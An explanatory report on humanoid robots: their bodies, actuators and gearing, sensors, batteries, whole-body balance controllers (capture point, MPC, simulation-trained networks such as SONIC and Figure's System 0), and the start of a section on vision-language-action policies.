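# Humanoid robots and their AI control stacks: the body, the hardware and the learned policy

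## What a humanoid robot is made of

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms, usually two legs, and a head or similar part that carries the cameras. Universities and companies have built them since the 1970s, for most of that time as research projects. Several companies now sell or lease them for work in factories and warehouses. A general-purpose humanoid is one that its maker intends for many different jobs in places laid out for people. The main argument for the human shape is that shelves, aisles and workstations already fit a human body, so a robot of about the same size should be able to use them as they are.

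One such robot, Digit, works at a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. It lifts plastic bins off small wheeled robots and sets them down on a conveyor. GXO puts the total so far at more than 100,000 bins, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

### From an instruction to a motor current

The job begins in a fleet program. Agility, the Oregon company that makes Digit, uses a program called Arc to coordinate the handover from wheeled robot to Digit to conveyor. The instruction "move this bin" then has to become electric current in a few dozen motors. Makers divide this work differently, but the following arrangement is common.

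Cameras photograph the bin while sensors in the joints report the positions of the arms and legs. A trained neural network takes in the images, the joint readings and the instruction, and outputs the next small movement, such as moving the hands a few centimetres forward and slightly closer together. It repeats this as the arms move. A faster controller runs below the network and maintains balance. Once the hands take the bin's weight, the robot's centre of mass shifts forward, so the controller has to lean the torso back and press harder through the toes while keeping the arms on their path. The controller sends each joint a target. Inside the joint, a small circuit board calculates how much current the motor needs. The motor turns, gears slow it down and multiply its turning force, the elbow bends, and a sensor measures the new angle. In the robot wrist that *DexWrist* (2025) describes,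 this innermost loop runs 1,000 times a second.

The *body* is the mechanical structure: the frame, joints, limbs and hands. It determines how far Digit can reach and how wide a bin fits between its hands. The *hardware stack* is the actuators, sensors, batteries, wiring, onboard computers and firmware (low-level programs stored inside components) that let the body move and sense. An *actuator* moves a joint and usually consists of a motor, a gear or screw, a position sensor and drive electronics. The actuators determine how heavy the bin can be and how long the arms can hold it up. The *learned policy* is the trained network that maps what the robot senses, and often an instruction, to its next movements, including where the hands go.

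The *control stack* is everything between the instruction and the motor currents. It runs from the policy at the top to the firmware in the joints at the bottom. Between them is the *whole-body controller*, the fast layer that keeps the robot balanced while its joints follow the requested movements. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot maker Figure, describes a version of this arrangement with a slow network for goals, a faster one for joint targets and a very fast one for balance.

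The line between hardware and software is not always clear in real robots. Joint firmware is control software, but it ships inside the actuator and depends on that actuator's motor, so this report counts it as hardware.

Calibration is harder to classify. Each robot needs its own corrections for the zero position of every joint, the direction its cameras point, and the torque a given motor current produces. In *AthenaZero*, a paper on a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs, Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate the torque at each joint from motor current alone. They say this requires proper characterisation of the actuator. The corrections can also become inaccurate as parts wear. In *RAIPAL*, a paper on a humanoid arm from the South Korean university KAIST, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a new gearbox under load and measured it as it wore in. Friction fell, and backlash,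 the small free play between gear teeth, grew. A policy that worked when the arm was new would later be controlling an arm that responds slightly differently.

Engineers train some controllers for one particular body. Figure's balance layer is a neural network with 10 million parameters, which Figure says replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. It takes in the state of the joints and outputs actuator commands. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human movement converted to joint motions. Agility also used simulation software to develop Digit's whole-body control, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Anyone can copy such a network onto another computer in seconds, but much of what it has learned is how one *embodiment*, a particular body with its own joints, sensors and proportions, swings and tips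 over. That knowledge may be of little use on a robot with longer legs.

Dividing the robot this way raises three questions. If the lower control layers depend so heavily on one body, why do robot programmes need a separate learned model that a team can develop away from the machine? When one hardware programme has learned to make motors, gears and batteries well, what part of that knowledge can another use? And what does a company have to show before its robot works near people? The last question already matters commercially. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers and that Agility has designed the new Digit 5 to work without them. The Chinese maker Unitree asks users of its H2 Plus to keep a safe distance between the robot and people.

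### Motors and gears

Most current humanoids run on electric motors. Hydraulics offer exceptional power for their size, but *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) describes them as complicated to integrate and demanding to maintain. Unitree lists a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, a common choice, for its H2 robot. In this type of motor, a ring of coils surrounds a rotor that carries magnets. Electronics switch the current from coil to coil so that the magnetic field keeps pulling the rotor round. The motor's torque, or turning force, rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current. Heat usually limits how hard a joint can work for a sustained period.

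Small motors work best spinning fast with little torque, but a knee or shoulder needs slow rotation with high torque, so nearly every joint has a transmission. In a planetary gearbox, a central "sun" gear drives several planet gears that roll around inside a toothed ring. With 12 teeth on the sun and 60 on the ring, the motor turns six times for each turn of the joint, a ratio of 6:1. A single set of planets is cheap and efficient, but in a small space its ratio can't go much beyond about 10:1.

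A harmonic drive, or strain-wave gear, reaches much higher ratios. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, a full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth, a ratio of 100:1. Harmonic drives have practically no backlash, but they lose a good deal of energy to friction. Because of this friction, robots that use them need an extra torque sensor at the joint, which adds cost and complexity, according to *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025).

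Digit 5's legs use a third type, the cycloidal drive, in which a lobed disc wobbles around inside a ring of pins. Screws instead turn rotation into a straight push. As the motor spins a threaded rod, a nut travels along it, much as in a car jack, and pushes a lever that bends the knee or ankle. One newton-metre of torque on a screw that advances 5 mm per turn gives a push of about 1,250 newtons before friction, roughly the weight of 127 kg.

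A gear ratio of N:1 multiplies the motor's torque by N, but it also divides the speed by N and makes the motor harder to move from outside. When someone pushes on the arm and the joint speeds up, the rotor has to speed up N times as fast. That takes N times the torque at the motor, and the gearbox multiplies that torque by N again on its way back to the joint. The rotor's inertia, its resistance to a change in speed, is therefore multiplied by N² at the joint. Engineers call this *reflected inertia*. Morgan and colleagues point out that friction in the rotor grows by the same factor.

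A joint is *back-drivable* if an outside force can easily turn it backwards through its gears. When a back-drivable arm bumps into something, it gives way, and the electronics can detect the bump as a change in the motor's behaviour. Designers who want this property use *quasi-direct drive*, a large, strong motor with a low gear ratio. There is no agreed cut-off for the gear ratio. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey, puts it under 10:1, while *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* gives a typical range of 5:1 to 15:1.

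### Holding 10 kg at half a metre

Take a joint that holds a 10 kg bin straight out, half a metre from the joint's axis. The torque is the weight times the distance:

τ = m · g · r = 10 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.5 m ≈ 49 N·m

That covers only the bin at rest, not the weight of the arm. Kim and colleagues calculate that a 4 kg human arm at its full reach of 0.79 m requires 12.8 N·m at the shoulder. Holding the bin at that distance as well would raise the total to about 90 N·m.

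The shoulder actuator in their robot arm weighs 1.5 kg and has a 22:1 gearbox. It can hold 56 N·m for 30 minutes, or 180 N·m for 26 seconds, so it can hold the bin at half a metre for half an hour, but not at full stretch. Heat accounts for the difference between the two ratings. Roughly three times the torque takes three times the current, which produces about ten times the heat. This actuator has no fan, so the heat has to escape through the metal of the arm. Holding a bin still does no mechanical work, but the motor draws current and warms up the whole time.

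The same motor would make a very different joint with a different gearbox. The figures below come from simple scaling of the published ones, ignoring friction and assuming that all the reflected inertia comes from the rotor.

| Gear ratio | Motor torque needed to hold 49 N·m | Top joint speed without load | Motor inertia at the joint | Extra mass felt at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.33:1 | 6.7 N·m | 38 rad/s | 0.006 kg·m² | 0.03 kg |
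| 22:1 | 2.2 N·m | 12.8 rad/s | 0.058 kg·m² | 0.23 kg |
| 80:1 | 0.6 N·m | 3.5 rad/s | 0.76 kg·m² | 3.0 kg |

A speed of 12.8 radians per second is about two full turns per second. This motor can sustain about 2.5 N·m for half an hour. With a 7.33:1 gear ratio, it would need more than two and a half times that torque to hold the bin, and it would soon overheat. At 80:1 it would barely get warm, but the joint would manage little more than half a turn per second, and anyone pushing on the hand would feel an additional 3 kg from this one rotor. For comparison, Morgan and colleagues cite 2.76 kg as the effective mass of an entire human arm at its end.

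The table overstates the benefit of low gear ratios because it keeps the motor fixed. A lower ratio requires a stronger motor, which has a heavier or wider rotor. Morgan and colleagues note that, under idealised scaling, reflected inertia stays the same for a given output torque and motor mass because the rotor's added inertia offsets the lower ratio. Low ratios help in practice because gears add inertia and friction of their own. When they compared their robot, AthenaZero, with three commercial arms geared at 80:1 or more, reflected rotor inertia more than doubled the effective mass at the wrist on the commercial arms but made little difference on AthenaZero.

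A controller can make a heavily geared arm act more like a light one by measuring the force on a joint and driving the motor so that the joint gives way. Morgan and colleagues put the practical reduction in apparent motor inertia at a factor of four to six. But the controller can only react after contact, so the first instant of a collision depends on the physical mass that is moving. No learned policy can reduce that mass, though it can move the arm slowly or keep it away from people.

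Low gearing makes a robot's motors draw more power and produce more heat under load. AthenaZero's designers deliberately relaxed the limits on both. The robot stands on a fixed base and draws on an external supply that can deliver 300 amperes at 48 volts, over 14 kW. It can hold a load for minutes, where a factory arm could do so indefinitely. A walking robot that carries its own battery leaves designers less freedom to relax these limits. That is presumably why Harpy, the two-legged robot in *System Identification of Thrust and Torque Characteristics for a Bipedal Robot* (2025), has harmonic drives in its legs, chosen for their balance of efficiency, low backlash and torque for their weight.

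Kim and colleagues tried to make an arm both strong and fast by using different gear ratios at different joints. The shoulder has the 22:1 actuators, and the wrist has smaller 7.33:1 actuators that turn up to seven times faster. The elbow has a linkage whose leverage changes with the joint's angle, giving an effective ratio of about 12:1 when the arm is nearly straight, for throwing, and 19:1 when it is bent, for lifting. The 8.9 kg arm held 20 kg for a minute, and its tip reached 20.6 m/s. However, its continuous payload is 5 kg, and adding a hand, which the arm lacks, would use up part of that.

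### Sensors and hands

An *encoder* measures the angle of a motor or joint, and each actuator has at least one. An *inertial measurement unit*, usually in the torso, combines gyroscopes and accelerometers to track how the robot is tilting and turning. These sensors give the robot *proprioception*, a sense of its own posture and motion, which is the minimum it needs to stay upright.

Cameras supply most of a robot's information about its surroundings. Unitree's H2 Plus has a stereo pair in the head, with a horizontal field of view of 140 degrees and everything beyond 0.4 m in focus. Unitree also offers cameras at the wrists, which let the robot see when it reaches into a cupboard and blocks the view from its head. Figure has put a camera in each palm of its Figure 03 for the same reason.

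Some robots measure force with strain gauges at the joints, which detect how much a piece of metal flexes under load. Others, including AthenaZero, have no force sensors and infer the force from motor current. This saves parts and avoids gauges that drift with heat and knocks, but it only works if outside forces can pass through the gears to the motor. Touch sensors in the skin measure contact directly. Figure states that each fingertip of Figure 03 can detect three grams. Unitree says the optional hand on its H2 Plus has over 1,000 sensing points per fingertip and a sensitivity of 0.005 newtons, or half a gram. These are the makers' numbers for new sensors, and Figure says it built its own because the ones on the market could not withstand real use.

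Hands vary more than any other part. The H2 Plus has 31 joint motors in its body, and two optional hands add 22 movable joints each, so more than half the robot's joints are below the wrists. Packing so many small motors into a 1.3 kg hand puts weight at the end of the arm, where it raises inertia most. AthenaZero's designers instead put three motors in the torso for each hand, which they work through cables like those on a bicycle brake. The hand has fewer motors than joints, so its fingers close around an object without separate control of every knuckle, which is enough to hold a baseball bat. Agility's Digit 5 has exchangeable tools and can carry a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, according to Claims Journal. A paddle may well be the better choice for lifting the same plastic bin by its sides all day.

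Placing mass closer to the trunk also helps the legs. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* reports that the MIT Humanoid, a research robot, has around 75% of its mass in its torso, which reduces the torque needed to swing its limbs. The survey adds that this arrangement has notable drawbacks.

### Batteries and onboard computers

The same survey lists batteries as one of the main hardware limits on humanoids. By Unitree's figures, the H2 carries 0.972 kWh and runs for about three hours, an average of about 320 watts. Very little of that energy goes into lifting objects. Raising a 10 kg bin by a metre takes 98 joules, so a full battery holds enough energy for over 35,000 such lifts. Nearly all of the charge goes into holding joints against gravity, overcoming friction, moving the robot's own limbs and running its computers, so a better gearbox or a stance that puts less load on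 the joints can extend working time as much as a bigger battery.

Makers deal with the short running time in different ways. Agility's current Digit works for 90 minutes after nine minutes of charging, a ratio of ten to one, compared with two to one for the previous Digit. Boston Dynamics' Atlas walks to a station and changes its own battery in three minutes. Figure 03 stands on a pad and charges at 2 kW through coils in its feet. Notebookcheck gives its stated running time as five hours and its battery capacity as 2.3 kWh. At that capacity, a full charge on the pad must take over an hour.

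A humanoid robot has at least two tiers of computers. Each actuator has its own small controller, which repeats one simple calculation at a fast, fixed rate and must always finish on time. In *DexWrist*, these boards sit inside the actuators and are connected in a chain along a single data cable. The learned policy needs something closer to a data-centre chip. The H2 Plus has an ordinary Intel processor for the robot's basic functions, a second one for the customer's own programs, and an Nvidia Jetson T5000 module for neural networks. The module has 128 GB of memory and a stated peak of 2,070 trillion low-precision calculations per second. This hardware lets a robot run a sizeable policy without a network connection, but the module draws power from the same battery as the legs.

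### Three current robots compared

The table gives the makers' figures for three humanoids. The Atlas figures come from a Boston Dynamics specification sheet (2026), and the H2 Plus figures come from Unitree's product page. The Digit 5 figures are Agility's launch figures, as reported in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) by 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet. Most of them also appear in Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026). Digit 5 is not yet on sale, but Agility plans early access in the first half of 2027 and commercial sales at the end of that year. The Digits now working in customers' warehouses are the older model.

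| | Digit 5 (Agility) | Atlas (Boston Dynamics) | H2 Plus (Unitree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 129 kg | 90 kg | about 70 kg |
| Height | 1.81 m | 1.9 m | 1.82 m |
| Payload | 22.7 kg | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg for an instant | arm: 7 kg rated, 15 kg peak |
| Running time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours, 2 with heavy lifting | about 3 hours |
| Joints | no count in the launch figures | 56 | 31, or 75 with two five-fingered hands |
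| Sensors | several types for detecting people, not itemised | cameras all round, touch in fingers and palms | stereo head camera, wrist cameras, inertial unit, touch in fingertips |

The figures within each row are less comparable than they look, especially for payload. Boston Dynamics gives separate figures for what Atlas can carry and what it can bear for an instant, Unitree rates the arm, and Agility gives one figure for what Digit can move. The H2 Plus's hand has a rated payload of 30 kg, more than four times what its arm can sustain. The mass figures are less of a problem, but Unitree lists "about 70 kg" for both the H2 Plus and the basic H2, even though the basic H2 comes without hands and a pair weighs 2.6 kg.

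A robot's running time depends on the work it does, but only Boston Dynamics gives a separate figure for heavy lifting, which is half its first figure. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* warns that scoring robots on peak torque, without considering heat or endurance, rewards designs that look good on a data sheet. Unitree lists a peak torque of 360 N·m for its largest leg joint but does not say how long the joint can sustain it. The KAIST shoulder could hold less than a third of its peak torque for half an hour.

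Figure 03 is missing from the table because Figure published too little to fill a column. Its launch announcement gives no payload or joint count, and gives the mass only as 9% less than the previous model's. It does mention foam padding over the places that could pinch a finger, which Figure added because it wants to sell the robot for homes.

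## How the robot keeps its balance and moves its whole body

A humanoid on two feet has *actively controlled stability*, meaning it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its posture. If they stop, it falls and can injure anyone close by, whereas a factory arm bolted to the floor stays in place when its program stops. The humanoid's whole-body controller must keep making these posture corrections while the robot reaches, picks up loads and lifts its feet.

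### What goes in and what comes out

Much of the published work on this layer uses the Unitree G1 robot, which has 29 joints and weighs about 34 kg. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Holosoma-Tracker*, describe a controller that Amazon built for it. Fifty times a second, a neural network receives 93 numbers about the robot's own state: the angle and speed of every joint, the rotation speed of the pelvis, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the network's own previous output. It also receives some of the same readings from the last 0.16 seconds. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, removed this history from a similar controller, errors in the position and tilt of the robot's base rose by 38–50%.

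The other input is the requested movement, which consists of the joint angles, joint speeds and pelvis orientation for the next 0.16 seconds. The request can come from a person in a virtual-reality headset, a recording or the learned policy. The network outputs a target angle for each of the 29 joints, and the joint firmware turns these angles into torque. The network gets no camera images, so it can react to an uneven floor only after a foot has landed on it.

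### The inverted pendulum

A very simple model explains why this layer has to be fast. Put all of the robot's mass *m* at one point, at height *h*, on a weightless leg that touches the floor at *p*. Call the horizontal position of the mass *x*. The floor pushes on the mass along the leg. If the mass stays at the same height, the upward part of that push must equal the weight, mg. The leg leans by x − p over a height of h, so the sideways part of the push is mg(x − p)/h. Dividing by the mass gives its acceleration:

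x″ = (g/h)(x − p)

The *linear inverted pendulum* accelerates away from *p*, whereas an ordinary pendulum accelerates back towards its resting point. The acceleration increases with distance from *p*. *Capture Steps* (2020) credits this model to Kajita and colleagues. On a real robot, *p* is the centre of pressure, the average point at which the floor pushes on the sole. The ankle motors can shift it by pressing down on the toes or the heel, but never past the edge of the foot.

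Position alone doesn't settle whether the robot will fall, because a mass that is still behind the foot may be moving fast enough to pass over it. The *capture point* combines position and speed:

ξ = x + x′ · √(h/g)

Differentiating this and substituting the pendulum equation gives ξ′ = √(g/h) · (ξ − p), so the distance between the capture point and the support point grows exponentially. For a mass at 0.9 m, √(h/g) is about 0.30 seconds, and an uncorrected error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.30 seconds. An error of 1 cm becomes 27 cm after one second.

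The point gets its name because a robot that puts its foot there comes to rest. According to the review *Dynamic Walking* (2020), Pratt and Hof arrived at the idea independently, and the model's biggest restriction is that it fixes the height of the mass. Newer work relaxes this restriction, and *Grounding the Three-Dimensional Divergent Component of Motion* (Schuller, 2026) builds on a three-dimensional version.

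### What a step does

While the capture point is under the foot, the ankles can move the centre of pressure beyond it and push the capture point back. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the largest sudden push that a robot can absorb this way as m · √(g/h) · Δ, where Δ is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the foot. For a 70 kg robot with 10 cm of foot in front of its centre of mass, this is 23 newton-seconds, or a push of 115 N for a fifth of a second.

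Bending at the hips or swinging the arms helps a little more. In the equations of *A Model Predictive Capture Point Control Framework for Robust Humanoid Balancing* (2023), a torque that turns the upper body shifts the effective support point by the torque divided by the robot's weight. A torque of 35 N·m shifts it by 5 cm on a 70 kg robot, but only until the torso can bend no further.

After that, the robot has to step. Suppose the capture point is 5 cm past the toes and the foot takes 0.4 seconds to swing forward. Even if the robot presses on its toes throughout the swing, the gap grows to 19 cm, so the foot has to land 19 cm past the toes. If it does, the capture point and the support point coincide, the gap stops growing, and the mass gradually comes to rest above the foot. If the robot starts the same step 0.3 seconds later, it has to reach 50 cm. In ordinary walking, each foot lands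 slightly short of the capture point, which keeps the robot moving forward.

### Why a slow model cannot balance the robot

The same formula shows how much an error grows between corrections. According to VIPS's catalogue page *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the reasoning layer of Figure's first Helix model ran at about 7 to 9 Hz.

| Corrections per second | Example | Growth of an error between corrections |
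|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Figure's balance layer | 0.3% |
| 200 | Figure's layer for joint targets | 1.7% |
| 50 | the controller of Cao and colleagues | 6.8% |
| 8 | the reasoning layer of the first Helix | 51% |
| 0.5 | a model that reasons for two seconds | about 740-fold |

In the last case, the robot falls long before the answer arrives. Eight corrections a second might in theory keep an undisturbed pendulum upright, but a reasoning layer works from a camera image taken before it began computing. If a foot slips just after that image, a quarter of a second can easily pass before the correction, and by then the error has more than doubled. The slow layers can choose where the hands should go, but something faster has to control balance.

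### Planning with a model

Before learned controllers became common, the standard method was *model predictive control* (MPC). The controller measures the robot's state and uses a simplified model to find the sequence of foot forces with the best predicted result over the next stretch of motion. It applies only the beginning of that sequence, then measures again and starts over.

Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *HULK*, write out a problem of this type. The state *s* has twelve numbers: three each for the position of the centre of mass, the orientation of the body, its linear momentum and its angular momentum. The unknowns *u* are the forces and torques at the feet, and at the wrists if they carry a load. Leaving out the weights on each term, the computer has to

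minimise Σ ( ‖sₖ − desired sₖ‖² + ‖uₖ‖² + ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² )

subject to sₖ₊₁ = Aₖsₖ + Bₖuₖ + eₖ

The three terms penalise straying from the requested motion, using large forces, and changing forces abruptly. The second line describes the physics. The weight of a carried object goes into *e*, so the plan makes the robot lean to counterbalance its load. Further constraints limit sideways forces to what the floor's friction can supply and allow no force from a foot in the air.

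These twelve numbers don't specify what each joint should do, so a second calculation, *whole-body optimisation*, searches for joint torques that produce the planned foot forces and move the hands as requested without exceeding the motors' limits.

MPC depends on an accurate model. Dang and colleagues also fix in advance where and when each foot will land, which keeps the problem of a type that computers can solve quickly. Neither the model nor the footstep schedule includes a hand unexpectedly hitting a table. MPC is still in use, though. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* describes a teleoperation system that combines Atlas's MPC with a virtual-reality interface to collect training data. By May 2026 the company was also training Atlas with reinforcement learning, according to Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid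 robot* (2026).

### Training a controller in simulation

In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries out actions, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored better. *Stubborn* (2026) notes that this has become a common approach to whole-body motion. Training takes place in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage.

Engineers used to write a separate score for each skill, such as walking or getting up. Most now have the robot imitate people. They convert motion-capture recordings to fit the robot's joints and proportions, a step called *retargeting*. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with about 700 hours of recordings for *SONIC*, a controller that NVIDIA built for the G1. They discarded motions that the robot could not perform, such as sitting on a chair that isn't there, and kept 611 hours.

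At every instant, the simulated robot earns points for matching the recording. For each kind of error, the share of points earned is exp(−error²/σ²). For the head, wrists and ankles, σ is 10 cm, so being 5 cm off earns 78% of the points, 10 cm earns 37% and 20 cm only 2%. SONIC's training subtracts points for jerky output, for joints pushed past their limits, and for touching things with parts of the body other than the wrists and ankles. The score contains no pendulum equation, and the network learns to balance because a robot that has fallen can't match a recording of someone walking.

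This takes a great deal of practice. Cao and colleagues ran 262,144 simulated robots in parallel on 64 graphics processors for 93 hours. The training totaled 250 billion time steps, or about 160 years of movement at 50 steps per second. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used far less computing, training each of their controllers in about 25 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The robot didn't fall under any of these controllers during 1,024 test motions in simulation.

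No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics during training. SONIC's training used floors with static friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6. It also shifted the centre of mass by up to 10 cm, shifted each joint's zero position by up to 0.01 radians, and pushed the robot at up to 0.5 m/s. *HuMiT* (2026) also varies the masses of the limbs and the strength of the motors' response. A network that handles all these variations has a good chance of handling the real robot, if that robot falls within their range.

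Engineers transfer the finished network by copying it to the robot's onboard computer, usually without training it further. This works only if the network doesn't depend on information that a real robot lacks. During training, a second network that estimates future scores can use exact speeds and positions from the simulator, but engineers don't copy that network to the robot. SONIC takes one to two milliseconds to calculate each output on the G1's computer.

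### From target angle to torque

The controllers described by Luo, Cao, Amadio and their colleagues all output target angles, and the same short formula in each joint turns them into torque:

τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd · q′

Here *q\** is the target angle, *q* is the measured angle and *q′* is the joint's speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. Both terms keep acting between the network's outputs, so a joint resists a knock immediately.

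Cao and colleagues set the stiffness Kp to the joint's reflected inertia multiplied by (2π × 10)², or about 3,950. For the KAIST shoulder actuator from the previous section, which has a reflected inertia of 0.058 kg·m², this gives about 230 N·m per radian. Holding the 10 kg bin at half a metre takes 49 N·m. The joint behaves like a spring and produces that torque only when it is 0.21 radians, or 12 degrees, away from its target, so the network has to aim 12 degrees above the position it needs. In effect, the network uses the target angle to set the torque. This explains why Cao and colleagues found that, in walking tests, both their controller and SONIC set ankle or waist targets outside the joint's physical range in about 12% of steps.

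### System 0 and two published controllers

Figure announced its balance layer, System 0, in January 2026. The company says it trained the network in more than 200,000 simulated environments with heavily varied physics. The table compares System 0 with SONIC and with Holosoma-Local, the main controller of Cao and colleagues.

| | System 0 (Figure) | SONIC (NVIDIA) | Holosoma-Local (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
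| Parameters | 10 million | 42 million | 12.8 million |
| Outputs per second | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Human motion | over 1,000 hours | 611 hours | about 850 hours |
| Parallel simulations | over 200,000 | about 524,000 | 262,144 |
| Results on a real robot | a four-minute kitchen demonstration | 123 of 124 motions completed | 73–85% success on three teleoperated tasks |

In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip along the way. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took. The demonstration therefore shows that the system can do the job, but gives little indication of how often the robot falls.

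Luo and colleagues tested SONIC on a real G1, which completed 123 of 124 motions with one attempt at each. A motion counted as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differed from the recording by more than 25 cm. The average position error was 26 mm across the body and 54 mm for the feet, compared with 22 mm and 29 mm in simulation. So few attempts can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 4%, which would mean many failures over a full shift, when a robot makes thousands of movements.

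The result also depends on the test motions and the rules for failure. When Cao and colleagues ran SONIC through a different set of 2,500 simulated motions, with different rules for failure, it completed 89.4% and their own controller completed 90.3%. *SONIC-K1* (2026) tested a version for a smaller robot and reported 97.4% success under SONIC's rule and 98.4% when only staying upright counted. Success was 93.1% in another simulator under a stricter rule that also covers foot position.

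Amazon's teleoperation figures come closest to measuring actual work, because a trial failed if the robot stumbled, dropped something or missed the box. The figures also include the operator's mistakes, so the 73% result for kneeling to pick up a can doesn't measure how often the robot fell.

A robot can also stay upright but drift off course. Holosoma-Local follows the requested pose relative to the robot's own body and has no measurement of where the robot is in the room. After hardware tests of 13.5 to 32 seconds, the robot stood on average 1.15 m from where the recorded motion ended. It drifted much less in simulations of the same motions. With a version that also received the robot's position from motion-capture cameras, the robot ended up 6 cm away. Without such a measurement, the layer above has to steer the robot back on course.

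### Where the balance layer fails

**Loads.** A 10 kg bin held 40 cm in front of a 70 kg robot shifts their combined centre of mass forward by 5 cm, half of the 10 cm margin in the earlier example. Unlike a shove, this shift lasts as long as the robot carries the bin. Dang and colleagues therefore trained one controller with steady forces on the wrists and another with large objects held against the body, and merged the two into a single network. In simulation with 10 kg on each arm, over half the G1's weight in total, the wrist-force controller followed speed commands more accurately than the alternatives. *System Implementation*, from a Carnegie Mellon project on lifting totes, also proposes a controller trained for forces on the hands. This kind of training may make unloaded motion less accurate. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's tests, it raised position errors in such motion by 5%.

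Wrist error can be a misleading measure of robustness to loads. Cao and colleagues added a backpack, cameras and grippers weighing 4.5 kg to simulated robots, and the wrist error fell for six of eight controllers. With those six, the wrists had been 8 to 25 mm too high, and the extra weight pulled them down to about the right place.

**Slippery floors.** In the pendulum model, the floor has to supply a sideways force of mg(x − p)/h, and friction allows at most μmg. The foot can therefore be no further than μh from the point below the mass. For a mass at a height of 0.9 m, the limit is 27 cm at a friction coefficient of 0.3, but only 9 cm at 0.1. On an oily patch, a step long enough to prevent a fall makes the foot slide. SONIC and Holosoma-Local both trained on floors with a coefficient of at least 0.3, so neither trained on floors that slippery.

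**Worn joints.** Both controllers were trained with errors of up to 0.01 radians in each joint's zero position. An error of that size at the ankle moves a mass 0.9 m above it sideways by 9 mm. Cao and colleagues set joint friction to zero in training, but the friction and backlash of the KAIST gearbox in the previous section changed as it wore in. The hardware tests above used short motions, so they can't show how these controllers perform after a year of shifts.

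**Unfamiliar motions.** SONIC failed in simulation on a "zombie crawl" and on sitting cross-legged. In the 2,500-motion test, it completed only 19.5% of motions on the ground, and Holosoma-Local completed 18.9%. Training data is one likely reason, since only 149 of Holosoma-Local's nearly 175,000 clips show someone getting up. A warehouse robot rarely needs to crawl, but it needs to get up after a fall.

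### Inspectable code and trained networks

An engineer can read the friction limit in an MPC program and change it. If the robot leans too far, the log contains the plan that made it lean. If the bins get heavier, the engineer can enter the new weight. A trained network has no such settings to edit. *RGB* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the difficulty of adding a new objective without retraining as a central weakness of learned controllers. It puts a model-based layer on top of the network to correct its output.

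Retraining can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. When Cao and colleagues penalised targets near or beyond the joint limits, the out-of-range targets disappeared and peak ankle torque fell. But tracking got worse on every test set, and the share of completed motions dropped from 90.7% to 88.0%. In a separate study of walking, they found that Holosoma-Local covered only about two thirds of the requested distance when walking to the left. This shortfall did not show up in the average scores. The hip motors were rarely at their torque limits, so those limits did not explain it. With a hand-written controller, engineers could have traced the sideways step through the code.

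The readability of hand-written controllers is a smaller advantage than it looks. Few people can keep track of all 109,504 lines of C++ that System 0 replaced, and a robot still falls if its program models the floor incorrectly, however readable the code is. Either kind of controller needs testing on the real machine. A direct comparison between hand-written and learned controllers is missing. Luo and colleagues measured SONIC against other learned controllers, and Figure published the number of lines it removed but not how often the robot fell before and after the change.

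A *control barrier function* is a mathematical rule that keeps a system within a safe set of states, here by limiting where the capture point may go. It normally runs on the robot and corrects any command that would break the rule. Dang and colleagues apply it only during training, by lowering the reward when the policy breaks the rule, so the robot needs no extra solver. In simulation, this improved their balance measure by 35.7% over training guided by MPC alone. But the policy only learns a tendency to follow the rule, and nothing on the robot enforces it as a hard limit.

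Some ordinary code still runs around the network. SONIC's software monitors joint speeds, motor temperatures and the age of incoming data, and triggers a stop if a joint moves too fast. On any stop, it sets Kp in the joint law to zero and keeps only the damping. The joints then resist motion but no longer hold a position, so a standing robot sinks to the floor.

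## How the learned policy turns images and instructions into movement

The whole-body controller follows movement commands without information about their purpose. When a robot works on its own, the learned policy produces these commands. Many developers of general-purpose robots now use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) as this policy. A VLA is a neural network that takes images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions.

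Developers usually start from a *vision-language model*, a network that has learned from huge amounts of web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Such a model can tell a plastic bin from a conveyor, but it hasn't been trained to control a robot arm. So developers add a part that outputs actions and train the combination on recordings of robots at work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of this type from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops policies for many different robots. The VLA is built on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters.

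### From pixels to joint targets

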